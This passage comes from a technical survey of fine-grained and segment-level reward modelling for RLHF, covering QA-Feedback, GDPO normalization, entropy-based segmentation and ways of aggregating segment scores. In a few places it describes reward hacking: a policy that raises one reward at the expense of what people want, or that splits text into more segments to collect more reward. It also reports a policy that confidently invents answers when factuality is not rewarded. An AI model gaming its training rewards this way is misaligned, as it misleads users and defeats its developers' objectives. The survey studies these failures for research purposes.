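The reward models' scores also favor the fine-grained policy, but they are weaker evidence because the same models were used to train it, which biases the scores in its favor. The factuality model detected no error in 81.6% of the fine-grained policy's sentences, compared with 78.1% for preference RLHF and 74.9% for the SFT model. Average completeness scores were 0.139, 0.101 and −0.053, respectively. All four systems scored within one point of each other, between 48.96 and 49.93, on RougeLSum, which measures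 overlap in wording with the human-written answers and was not part of the reward.

Unlike the toxicity experiment, this one cannot isolate the effect of denser rewards, because the two RLHF systems also differ in the number of reward models, in how accurate those models are and in what the annotators were asked. The three rewards also do not add up to the preference score, so the two policies were trained to maximize different objectives.

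### How the rewards compete

Text that makes an answer more complete often makes it less relevant. Wu and colleagues trained policies with three different relevance weights, keeping the factuality weight at 0.5 and the completeness weight at 0.3.

| Relevance weight | Sub-sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | RougeLSum | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
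| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 48.99 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 48.72 | 110 |

Halving the relevance weight made answers almost 50% longer (length was probably measured in tokens, since answers were limited to 200 tokens). The answers also scored higher on factuality under the reward model, because the extra text was mostly copied from the passages and copied text is rarely false.

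The reward values help explain the change. A true but irrelevant sentence with one comma counts as two sub-sentences. It earns 0.5 for factuality but loses the relevance weight twice, once for each sub-sentence. The total is −0.3 at a relevance weight of 0.4, −0.1 at 0.3 and +0.1 at 0.2. Before the KL penalty, adding such a sentence therefore increases the total reward only at the lowest weight.

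One test question asks when the French joined the American Revolution. When the relevance reward has a weight of 0.4, the answer covers the secret shipments of 1775 and the alliance of 1778. At 0.3, it adds that Britain declared war on France in March 1778. At 0.2, it only adds the names of two treaties to the sentence about Britain declaring war. Wu and colleagues read 30 sets of answers and found that in 24 of them, shorter answers were more relevant and longer ones were more factual and complete.

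The competition between the rewards also appeared during training. The relevance reward rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while the completeness reward fell at first and then recovered. The factuality reward rose throughout. Wu and colleagues compare relevance to precision and completeness to recall, which often trade off against each other in search.

Removing one reward model at a time shows what each contributes. These results come from the development set, so the first row differs slightly from the results above.

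| Reward models used | Sub-sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied long stretches of the passages, and its answers came close to the length limit. When asked how much it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, it described the whole salvage operation and then repeated its sentence about the total cost.

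Without the factuality model, the policy answered directly and often invented the answer. For example, it put the cost of raising the ship at about $2 billion, which in the passages is the cost of the entire disaster, including compensation and scrapping. The relevance model is not given the passages, so it scores a confident false answer highly. This is the most worrying of the three failures, because a reader who sees only the short answer has no reason to doubt it.

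Removing the completeness model hurt performance the least. The completeness score was still above the SFT model's 0.065, probably because the factuality model also rewards additional true sentences. The completeness reward comes only once per answer, so it has less weight in the total.

### Choosing the weights

Wu and colleagues found their reward weights by trial and error, and each training run took about 15 hours on two A100 GPUs. This is practical with three rewards and a small model, but would not be with a large model or a dozen rewards. There is also no single correct trade-off between short and thorough answers. They present the choice as an advantage, since a developer can train a concise model for some users and a detailed one for others.

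A weight also means little unless the rewards have comparable spreads. Suppose that a trainer adds up several independent rewards and then compares responses within a group, as GRPO does. The correlation between the resulting advantage and reward $k$ is

$$\frac{w_k \sigma_k}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2 \sigma_j^2}}$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group. The raw completeness scores in QA-Feedback have a standard deviation of about 8.3, and a reward that is always +1 or −1 has at most 1. With equal weights, the advantage would have a correlation of 0.99 with completeness and only 0.12 with the other reward. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies this bias toward high-variance rewards as a cause of reward hacking, in which a policy raises one score at the expense of what people want. Its remedy is to rescale each reward by its variance, and it reports better results on translation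 and instruction following.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, develop a similar idea at NVIDIA. They normalize each reward separately among the responses to one prompt and only then apply the weights:

$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad A_i = \sum_k w_k A_{k,i}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for response $i$, and $\mu_k$ is the group's mean for that reward. A final normalization over the whole training batch keeps the advantages from growing as the number of rewards increases.

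The main argument for GDPO is that GRPO can lose information about how much better one response is than another. Suppose there are two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the second earns both, GRPO gives the same advantages, because the standard deviation it divides by has doubled. GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41 in the second case, so the better response has more influence on training.

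Normalizing each reward separately does not resolve a real conflict between rewards, so somebody still has to decide which one matters more. If three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on relevance and 0, 0 and 1 on completeness, the normalized scores for the two rewards are exact opposites, and with equal weights they add up to zero for every response. Liu and colleagues nevertheless give this pattern as one in which GDPO preserves a distinction that GRPO loses.

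GDPO usually did better than GRPO in experiments. On a tool-calling test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five runs, and it followed the required format 80.7% of the time instead of 76.3%. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, a simpler fix that others had adopted for a different reason, left the model unable to produce the format at all. On mathematics with a limit on length, GDPO did better in most comparisons and GRPO did slightly better in a few.

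Changing the reward weights had little effect in the mathematics task. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of overlong answers to competition problems changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only at 0.25. They think this is because keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With this change, the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7% on the competition problems, while its share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

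A similar condition might suit long-form answers. For example, the completeness reward could give credit for covering a passage only if the sentence that covers it is accurate. This would discourage the policy from trading accuracy for coverage, but the factuality model's mistakes would then affect the completeness reward too. Liu and colleagues' rewards all score whole responses, so their results do not show how to normalize scores when responses have different numbers of segments.

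Other researchers quickly adopted GDPO. *Decomposer* (2026) applies it to turning symbolic music into programs, *APE* (2026) to improving prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) to training a search agent.

### AI feedback and larger models

GPT-2 large and T5-large were already small and old in 2023, and current chat models are far more capable. Wu and colleagues also tried ChatGPT, with one example in the prompt, and found that its answers were mostly concise and factual but lacked the background needed to clear up ambiguous questions. A current model would start with fewer of the errors that their rewards corrected, so the size of their gains is weak evidence of what the same method would achieve today.

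Wu and colleagues asked whether a model such as GPT-4 could replace the human annotators. Jing and Du (2024), in *FGAIF*, tried AI feedback on LLaVA-7B, a model that answers questions about images and has roughly nine times as many parameters as T5-large. Such models often describe things that are not in the picture. Jing and Du collected their labels in three steps:

1. LLaVA described images, and a program split each description into sub-sentences.
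2. ChatGPT broke each sub-sentence into simple claims about which objects are present, what they look like and how they relate to each other.
3. LLaVA 1.5, a newer version of the model, checked each claim against the image. A single false claim was enough to mark the sub-sentence as wrong for that type of error.

They trained one reward model for each of the three types and used PPO with a reward at the end of each sub-sentence, much as Wu and colleagues had done. On MMHal-Bench, a test for invented content, the share of faulty responses was 67% without reinforcement learning and 36% with the three reward models. A single conventional reward model, also trained on AI-labelled data, lowered it only to 60%. The difference was smaller on other tests. On POPE, which asks whether particular objects are in a picture, the F1 score was 81.0 without reinforcement learning, 81.4 with the single reward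 model and 83.4 with all three.

All three reward models helped. Removing the one for objects raised the share of faulty responses on MMHal-Bench from 36% to 56%, and removing either of the others raised it to about 45%. LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier model of the same size trained on human preferences, gave faulty responses 68% of the time. The policy's responses were about as long as LLaVA-RLHF's, so it did not reduce faults simply by saying less.

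This comparison is somewhat fairer than the one on QA-Feedback because both kinds of reward model learned from AI labels, but it still changes the density of the rewards and the number of reward models at the same time. The labels may also be unreliable, since LLaVA 1.5 may make the same mistakes as the model it is checking. Jing and Du argue that checking one short claim is easier than describing a whole image, so the checker should make fewer mistakes than the policy. That seems reasonable for random errors, but less so for objects that both models consistently misidentify.

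In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues train an evaluator for text called FenCE. It checks individual claims against documents gathered with various tools, and writes a critique along with each score. The documents provide evidence from outside the policy, so any blind spots the evaluator shares with the policy matter less.

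## Where should one segment end and the next begin?

The policy generates many thousands of new responses during training, and a program has to divide each one into segments. Wu and colleagues used sentences and clauses because their annotators agreed at that level. Methods that learn from whole-response preferences have no marked errors to guide the choice, so they cut either at punctuation or where a language model is uncertain about the next token.

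### Cutting at punctuation

Splitting text at punctuation requires only string matching, and most of the resulting segments are grammatically complete. Yin and colleagues use such a rule as a baseline. They call it sentence-level, but it also splits at commas, colons, semicolons and line breaks, so many segments are clauses or shorter.

Segments split at punctuation vary widely in length. An opening "Yes," becomes its own segment, while a 40-word sentence without a comma gets a single score. A simple splitter will also cut "4,000" at its comma. *Adaptive Segment-level Reward* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) criticizes step-by-step reward methods for depending on punctuation.

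Splitting at sentence boundaries works worst on text that does not consist of sentences. *BoundRL* (2025) trains a model to divide language-model prompts, which often contain code and structured data. Even an ideal splitter that always picked the best available sentence boundaries did poorly on these prompts. Chat responses also contain code, tables and recipes, so they pose the same problem.

### Cutting where the next token is uncertain

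The alternative measures uncertainty by the entropy of the SFT model's next-token distribution:

$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid x, y_{<i})\,\log p(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

The sum covers every token $v$ in the vocabulary, $x$ is the prompt, and $y_{<i}$ is the response before token $i$. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and $\log k$ when $k$ tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, an entropy of 1.75 corresponds to a choice among about 5.8 equally likely tokens.

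The rule assumes that the beginning of a phrase strongly constrains the rest of it, while a new phrase could start in many ways. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) used it to generate responses one segment at a time, with a reward model deciding which segments to keep. Yin and colleagues adapted it for training, in four steps:

1. Run the SFT model over the prompt and the finished response. One pass gives the next-token distribution at every position.
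2. Compute the entropy $H_i$ at each position.
3. Compare $H_i$ with the entropy cutoff $c$. If $H_i > c$, token $i$ starts a new segment and token $i-1$ ends the previous one. The first token always starts a segment.
4. Pass the segments to the reward model, which gives each one a score.

They split the preference data into segments once, before training the reward model. During PPO, they use the same frozen SFT model to split every response that the policy samples. PPO already runs that model over each response to compute the KL penalty, so the splitting should add little computation.

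The answer about *Middlemarch* shows the effect of the cutoff. Suppose the SFT model gives these invented entropies:

| Happy | to | help | George | Eliot | wrote | that | novel | published | in | eight | parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

| Cutoff | Resulting segments | Average length |
|---|---|---|
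| 1.5 | Happy to help / George Eliot wrote / that novel / published in / eight parts | 2.4 tokens |
| 1.75 | Happy to help / George Eliot wrote that novel / published in eight parts | 4 tokens |
| 2.25 | Happy to help / George Eliot wrote that novel published in eight parts | 6 tokens |

With a cutoff of 1.75, "George" and "published" exceed it, which gives the three segments used earlier. At 1.5, "that" and "eight" exceed it too, and the reward model has to score "published in" before the text gives any detail that could be right or wrong. At 2.25, the key fact and the closing detail share one reward, so a wrong number of parts would also lower the reward for naming the correct author.

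A cutoff of 0 makes every token a segment, because the entropy of a language model's predictions is always above 0. A very high cutoff makes the whole response one segment, because entropy cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 11.8 for 128,000 tokens. Yin and colleagues use a cutoff of 0 for their token-level baseline and 1,000 for their whole-response baseline.

### The models, data and benchmarks

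The main experiments start from Phi-3-mini Instruct, a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model that had already been through preference training. The experiments also use a supervised fine-tuned checkpoint of Phi-3.1-mini and a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama-3-8B. Each starting model initializes the policy, the reward model and the value model, and a frozen copy of it splits the text into segments. The cutoff is 1.75 for the Phi models and 2.0 for Llama.

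The reward models learn from preference-700K, which merges several public datasets of comparisons between whole responses. The prompts for PPO come from the UltraFeedback dataset, and the policy writes one response of at most 1,024 tokens to each. The KL coefficient is 0.01.

Three benchmarks measure how well the trained policy follows open-ended instructions:

| Benchmark | Test cases | Measure |
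|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 instructions | How often a judge prefers the policy's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, with and without a correction for length |
| Arena-Hard | 500 difficult user queries | How often a judge prefers the policy's answer to that of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4 |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn conversations | Average score from 1 to 10 |

Yin and colleagues say they used GPT-4o as the judge, although for AlpacaEval they also name an annotator based on GPT-4 Turbo. Language-model judges tend to favor long answers, so AlpacaEval has a length-controlled win rate. The other two measures have no such correction, so the paper gives the length of the Arena-Hard answers alongside the scores.

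### Which cutoff worked best?

Yin and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini with cutoffs of 1.5, 1.75, 2.0 and 2.25. The 1.5 cutoff gave clearly weaker policies, and the team suggests this is because it produces incomplete segments, which are harder for the reward model to score. The other three did much better, with segments averaging 10 tokens at 1.75 and 22 at 2.25.

The paper equates 10 to 22 tokens with "about 3 to 7 words", which is almost certainly too low because it implies more than three tokens per word. Ordinary English text has about 1.3, so the segments average roughly 8 to 17 words, the length of a clause or short sentence rather than a phrase. The punctuation baseline, which cuts at commas, may well produce segments of similar length. If so, comparing it with the entropy rule mainly tests where to cut rather than how often.

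The ablation cannot separate those two factors, because a lower cutoff changes both. A run with random cuts of the same average length would have helped, but the paper does not report one. The paper also compares the cutoffs on the benchmarks it uses for its main results, so the best cutoff may look slightly better than it would on new prompts.

In theory, the benefit of smaller segments depends on the type of feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du et al.) analyzes learners that receive feedback on each of $m$ segments of an episode. Increasing $m$ exponentially reduced the reward lost during learning when the feedback was a yes-or-no outcome, but made little difference when it was the sum of the rewards in the segment. Preference data provide less feedback than either setting, with only one label per comparison.

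### Does uncertainty mark a boundary of meaning?

Yin and colleagues show their segments in two short texts, on Buddhism and on earthquakes, and the cuts look sensible. Most larger-scale measurements come from mathematical reasoning, where researchers study uncertain tokens as "forks" where an argument could go in another direction.

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found the pattern the entropy rule needs when it measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition problems. Over half had an entropy below 0.01. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "however", "because" and "suppose", which link one part of an argument to the next, while those with the lowest were often word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

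*Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026) adds evidence that the uncertain points matter for reward. It compares entropy with changes in a value model's prediction between consecutive tokens. Large changes were more common at high-entropy tokens, and the association was stronger late in training. However, expected reward can change in the middle of a phrase, so this supports entropy as a guide to important choices more than to phrase boundaries.

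Paragraph breaks allow a more direct test, since a new paragraph nearly always begins a new unit of meaning. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (Jeon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured entropy in four reasoning models' failed solutions to competition problems. Entropy averaged 0.60 to 0.99 just after a paragraph break and 0.27 to 0.41 elsewhere. Between 18% and 35% of the most uncertain positions were within two tokens of a break. Breaks make up 2% to 3% of positions, so these five-token windows would cover about 10% to 16% of the text. The most uncertain positions are therefore about twice as common near a break as chance would predict, but most of them are elsewhere. These figures support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that every break is a fork.

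With a cutoff of 1.75, the entropy rule would also miss more than half of these breaks, because the median entropy after a break was at most about 1.0 for all four models. Reasoning models are unusually predictable when writing mathematics, and chat models may behave differently, but they also produce predictable openings. After the first item of a numbered list, the "2" that opens the next item is nearly certain, so the rule places the cut after the number, if at all.

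Context makes sentence openings more predictable as well. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) measured surprisal, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. In German, surprisal jumped by 18.4 at the first word of a sentence when the model had no context, but by only 4.4 when it had the preceding discourse. In English, the jump at the first word was 13.4 without context and disappeared with it, although a jump of 3.3 remained when surprisal was averaged over the first two words. An SFT model that cuts a response into segments has the preceding text, so the figures with context are the relevant ones.

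The opposite error, a cut inside a phrase, occurs wherever a name, number or adjective is hard to predict. In the *Middlemarch* example, "eight" is uncertain because the novel could have appeared in any number of parts, not because a new thought begins there. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a choice between "company" and "company's", which raises the entropy but hardly changes the meaning. *ARES* (2025) excludes single letters and digits from its count of uncertain tokens because they carry little meaning alone. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most tokens that helped to plan a solution were among the 30% with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens did so. Many of the others only varied the wording. This result is weaker evidence about boundaries, since an ordinary new clause need not plan anything.

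A misplaced cut does limited damage. The reward model's input includes everything before the segment, so its score for "eight parts" is still conditioned on "published in". The fragment before the cut is harder to score, for the same reason that single tokens are.

### Why one cutoff does not suit every model

In chat, a cutoff of 1.75 produces segments that average 10 tokens, so about one token in ten exceeds it. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that only one token in 200 exceeded about 1.55 to 1.60 in two collections of mathematical solutions. A cutoff of 1.75 would therefore produce segments averaging at least 200 tokens in those collections, which brings back much of the sparse-reward problem.

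Fine-tuning also shifts entropy. Two of the models Jeon and colleagues tested are differently trained versions of Qwen3-8B, and their average entropies after a paragraph break were 0.60 and 0.99.

The tokenizer matters because the rule looks at tokens, while uncertainty about meaning concerns words. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) treats the two as separate quantities. They are related by

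$$H(\text{word}) = H(\text{first token}) + H(\text{remaining tokens} \mid \text{first token})$$

so the entropy of the first token can only understate that of the word. Suppose eight words are equally likely. If each is a single token, the entropy is $\log 8 \approx 2.08$, and a cutoff of 1.75 makes a cut. If the words share four first fragments, two words to each, the entropy is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ at the first fragment and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ at the second. Neither exceeds 1.75, so the same uncertainty produces no cut.

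A relative cutoff avoids part of this problem. *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* ranks the tokens in each response by uncertainty and cuts at a fixed top percentage. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) also computes a separate threshold for each response. The drawback is that a highly predictable response gets as many cuts per hundred tokens as an unpredictable one, even if it has fewer distinct parts.

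A minimum length prevents very short segments. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* sets one for its low-entropy segments. *Believe Your Model* (2026) tried cutting reasoning at every token with entropy above 0.672, the level that 20% of tokens exceeded in Wang and colleagues' data. This made the steps far too short, so it added a minimum length of 200.

### When the policy changes during training

The model that cuts the text stays frozen while the policy learns. If the current policy made the cuts instead, segments would tend to become fewer and longer during training, because reinforcement learning tends to make a policy more certain. In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026), entropy fell by a factor of two to three in the parts of the task where the policy became confident. Halving every entropy in the *Middlemarch* example would leave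 no token after the first above 1.2. With the cutoff still at 1.75, the whole answer would be one segment, and segment-level training would become whole-response training.

A frozen model avoids this, and it keeps the segments in PPO similar to those the reward model was trained on. But the policy may come to write text that the SFT model would rarely produce, where the SFT model's uncertainty is a less reliable guide to segment boundaries. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics for 1,360 steps and compared the most uncertain 20% of positions before and after training, using the same responses. The two sets overlapped by 87%, whereas chance would give 20%, so the locations of uncertainty are fairly stable even though its level changes. The same stability has not been shown for PPO on chat, where the policy may change its style more than its reasoning.

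The policy's wording can also affect where segments are cut. PPO maximizes the sum of the segment rewards, and text that is harder for the SFT model to predict can add rewards to that sum by splitting the response into more segments.

### Other signals for a boundary

Several newer methods place boundaries using the probability of the token the policy chose. *AdaptiveStep* (2025) starts a new reasoning step where this probability is low, with the threshold set so that a chosen proportion of tokens fall below it. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) also cuts at improbable tokens, but it uses the segments to compute advantages, not to train a reward model.

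The two signals can disagree. If one token has a probability of 95% and five others have 1% each, the entropy is only 0.28, and the entropy rule never cuts there. The probability rule cuts whenever the policy picks one of the five unlikely tokens, which may be where it makes a mistake. In an example from *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025), a model calculating the value of some maple trees should have multiplied 24 by 300 dollars but wrote 600 times 300, and it gave the digit 6 a low probability. The paper's method counts tokens with a probability below 90% and ends a segment after a fixed number of them, so that each segment contains about the same number of possible turning points.

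*Swordsman* (2026) starts a new segment where entropy rises sharply, rather than where it is high. The method was designed for diffusion language models, which do not have to write from left to right, but it also applies to ordinary text. In the *Middlemarch* example, the rises peak at "George", "wrote", "published" and "eight". The cut before "wrote" separates the subject from the rest of the clause, which no cutoff in the earlier table does. However, the cut before "eight" shows that the rule can still split a phrase at an uncertain word.

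The most direct way to test whether a token choice matters is to change the token and generate the rest of the response again. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* does this at positions selected by entropy, checking whether different tokens lead to different outcomes. The test can rule out choices that don't affect the outcome, such as "company" or "company's", but it requires many extra generations per response. It also requires a way to tell whether the outcome changed, which is easier for a mathematical answer than for a chat response.

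## How can segment scores be learned from whole-response preferences?

A segment-level reward model has to learn a score for each segment, but people who compare whole responses don't score individual segments. Yin and colleagues therefore average the model's segment scores within each response and apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the two averages.

### From segment scores to one comparison

The reward model's output at the end of segment $j$ is that segment's score, $r_j$, which can depend on the prompt and all the text up to that point. A response with $m$ segments gets the score

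$$e(x,y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j$$

and the loss is the usual one with $e$ in place of the whole-response reward:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(e(x,y_w) - e(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Let $P$ be the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made, and let $m_w$ and $m_l$ be the numbers of segments in the preferred and rejected responses. Differentiating the loss for one pair gives

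$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_j} = -\frac{1-P}{m_w} \;\text{ (preferred)}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_j} = +\frac{1-P}{m_l} \;\text{ (rejected)}$$

For each preference label, gradient descent raises the scores of all segments in the preferred response and lowers the scores of all segments in the rejected one. Within each response, every segment's score changes by the same amount.

Suppose people prefer the *Middlemarch* answer to "Happy to help. Many Victorian novelists used pen names." The *Middlemarch* answer's segments score −0.1, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.37. The other answer's two segments score −0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.10. The difference is 0.27, so $P = \sigma(0.27) \approx 0.57$, and the loss is also 0.57. The table shows one gradient step of size 1, assuming each score can change independently.

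| Segment | Appears in | Score before | Change | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy to help | both | −0.10 | +0.14 − 0.22 | −0.17 |
| George Eliot wrote that novel | preferred | 0.80 | +0.14 | 0.94 |
| published in eight parts | preferred | 0.40 | +0.14 | 0.54 |
| Many Victorian novelists used pen names | rejected | 0.30 | −0.22 | 0.08 |

The averages are now 0.44 and −0.04, and $P$ rises to 0.62. The closing detail's score rose as much as that of the author's name, although the name probably decided the comparison. The greeting's score fell, even though the greeting is identical in both answers, because it makes up half of the rejected answer and only a third of the preferred one. If people tend to prefer longer answers, this effect will lower the scores of common openings, which may partly explain why Yin and colleagues found low rewards for greetings.

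### What the aggregation function assumes

Averaging segment scores assumes that people judge a response by the typical quality of its parts. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of choosing how to combine scores to suit the task, and applied it to token scores. Earlier work on robots added up the rewards, which makes sense when a robot should keep walking for as long as possible, but less sense for summaries, which do not improve merely by getting longer.

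The choice can reverse a ranking. The table compares the *Middlemarch* answer with an invented answer of five bland segments that score 0.3 each.

| Aggregation function | What it assumes people judge by | *Middlemarch* answer | Bland answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | typical quality | **0.37** | 0.30 |
| Sum | total content | 1.1 | **1.5** |
| Maximum | the best segment | **0.8** | 0.3 |
| Minimum | the worst segment | −0.1 | **0.3** |

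If people preferred the *Middlemarch* answer, a model trained with the sum or the minimum would have to change its segment scores to fit that choice. The same labels can therefore lead to different segment scores, depending on the function used to combine them. A minimum might suit safety training, where one dangerous sentence can spoil an otherwise good response, because an average would dilute that sentence's effect on the total score.

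Yang and colleagues used smooth versions of the maximum and minimum, so that every token still receives some gradient. Leaving out a scale factor, these are

$$e_{\max} = \beta \log \sum_{j} \exp(r_j/\beta), \qquad e_{\min} = -\beta \log \sum_{j} \exp(-r_j/\beta)$$

where $\beta$, here a temperature and not the KL coefficient, controls how closely they follow the extreme values. They compared the functions on two tasks. The first was to generate five-token prompts that help another model classify text. The second was to summarize news with T5-small, using an automatic metric to simulate the preferences.

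| Function | Accuracy, movie reviews | Accuracy, news topics | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-1, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 92.6 | 82.8 | 40.94 | 33.62 |
| Sum | same as average | same as average | 40.70 | 33.27 |
| Soft minimum | 91.9 | 82.4 | 40.78 | 33.57 |
| Soft maximum | 91.2 | 83.3 | 39.98 | 32.50 |

The average and the sum are equivalent for prompts, because all the prompts have the same length. Yang and colleagues argue that the maximum suits prompts, where one good keyword such as "Category" can account for most of the prompt's effect. The evidence is weak, since the maximum leads by 0.5 points on news topics and the standard deviations are about 1.5. On summaries, the average beat the sum by a small but consistent margin, with standard deviations below 0.1.

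The soft maximum and soft minimum also depend on length. If all $m$ tokens score $r$, the soft maximum equals $r + \beta\log m$ and the soft minimum equals $r - \beta\log m$. Yang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2 and kept token rewards between 0 and 1. With those settings, a text more than 1.65 times as long as another always scores higher under the soft maximum and lower under the soft minimum, whatever its tokens score. Length may therefore have contributed to the poor summaries from the soft maximum, along with the reason Yang and colleagues give, that a few keywords do not make a good summary.

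Yin and colleagues chose to average segment scores after reading examples from their training data. In one, a user asks which trees live longest. The preferred response names bristlecone pines and gives an age of about 4,000 years, while the rejected response discusses soil and climate. They interpret this as a difference in average quality, but the maximum segment score would explain the preference equally well, because one phrase answers the question. Their ablations do not test another function.

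### The labels do not determine the segment scores

Swapping the first two scores of the *Middlemarch* answer gives the greeting 0.8 and the author's name −0.1. The average is still 0.37, so the new scores fit the label equally well. A response with $m$ segments has $m-1$ independent ways to change its scores without changing their average. If each response had 20 segments, the roughly 700,000 labels in Yin and colleagues' data, each comparing two responses, would have to determine 28 million scores.

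More data would not remove all of this freedom. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if people choose according to summed rewards and the Bradley-Terry model, even unlimited comparisons of complete episodes determine the rewards only up to potential shaping, the form of reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. Rewards for situations that never arise also remain unknown. The swap above is an example of potential shaping with $\gamma = 1$. Setting the shaping function $\Phi$ to 0.9 after the greeting, and to zero at the other segment boundaries, adds 0.9 to the greeting's score and subtracts 0.9 from the next one.

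Shaping does not mislead the policy, but the scores can still be useless as dense feedback. A model could give the last segment the score for the whole response and every other segment zero, which would fit the labels perfectly but bring back the sparse reward. The guarantee for the policy also depends on knowing exact choice probabilities. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) constructs decision problems in which a reward fits noise-free preferences but its best policy conflicts with that of the true reward. Real datasets usually contain only one label per pair, so they give only indirect evidence of how strong each preference is.

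The segment scores also have no natural zero. This matters more than it does for whole responses, because adding a constant to every segment score changes the total that PPO maximizes by an amount that depends on the number of segments.

Skalse and colleagues also show that comparing fragments would remove the ambiguity if people could compare any two fragments, including a single step against nothing. For chat, people would have to judge whether "Happy to help" is better than no greeting, which requires a new kind of annotation.

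### What shapes the scores instead

One network scores every segment, and it tends to give similar scores to similar phrases in similar contexts. Greetings occur in both good and bad responses, so scoring them highly would help predict few preference labels. Correct names occur more often in preferred responses, so raising their scores fits many pairs at once. This generalization across responses is the main reason to expect sensible segment scores. It works best for content that recurs often, since the network has few similar cases to learn from when a mistake is unusual.

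The left-to-right model adds a stricter limit. If two responses begin with the same greeting and then name different authors, the greeting must receive the same score in both, so the score difference between the right and the wrong author can only appear at the name or later. The loss does not require it to appear at the name. The score for "published in eight parts" could include credit for the name before it, because the model has already processed that name when it scores the detail.

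A training method can also impose its own rule for dividing a whole-response reward among sentences. *S2T-RLHF* prevents any single high-scoring sentence from dominating, on the grounds that other important sentences would otherwise get too little reward. This may help keep training stable, but the designers chose the rule, and it adds no information about what people liked.

In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trains a reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss on the final score, plus a penalty on the squared difference between the final score and the output at each earlier token. The output that minimizes this penalty is the expected final score given the text so far, so the change in output over a segment estimates how much the segment raised or lowered the expected final score. A second penalty discourages jumps in output between neighboring tokens.

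His results also show that preference labels do little to constrain a reward model's earlier outputs. Ordinary reward models picked the better response only 48% to 60% of the time when given the first half of each. With the penalties, models of the same sizes did so 58% to 89% of the time, while accuracy on complete responses changed by less than one percentage point. However, the expected final score depends on how the response is likely to continue as well as on the quality of the text already written.

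### Why heat maps are weak evidence

Yin and colleagues color two sample texts by reward to support their segment scores. In the text about Buddhism, the segment-level model rewards key phrases more, while the token-level model often favors fragments of words. The text about earthquakes repeats the same sentences, and the segment-level model gives these repetitions consistently low scores, while the token-level model does not.

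The repetition example is more informative because most people would agree in advance that repeated sentences deserve little reward. But the team selected both examples and did not report how often the model gets such cases wrong. Readers can usually find a reason why a darkly shaded phrase matters. Many ways of dividing the same average score among segments also fit the labels, so a plausible pattern in one response is weak evidence that the scores in another will make sense.

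A better test compares the scores with errors that somebody has located independently. ProcessBench does this for steps in mathematical solutions. Nikulkov trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model using only labels for whether the final answer was correct. It reached an average F1 score of 44.9, the best result among the models in his comparison that had no step labels. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on step labels reached 78.3, though part of the gap is probably due to size. The marked sentences in QA-Feedback would allow a similar test of segment scores in ordinary text.

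### Scoring each sentence by the change it makes

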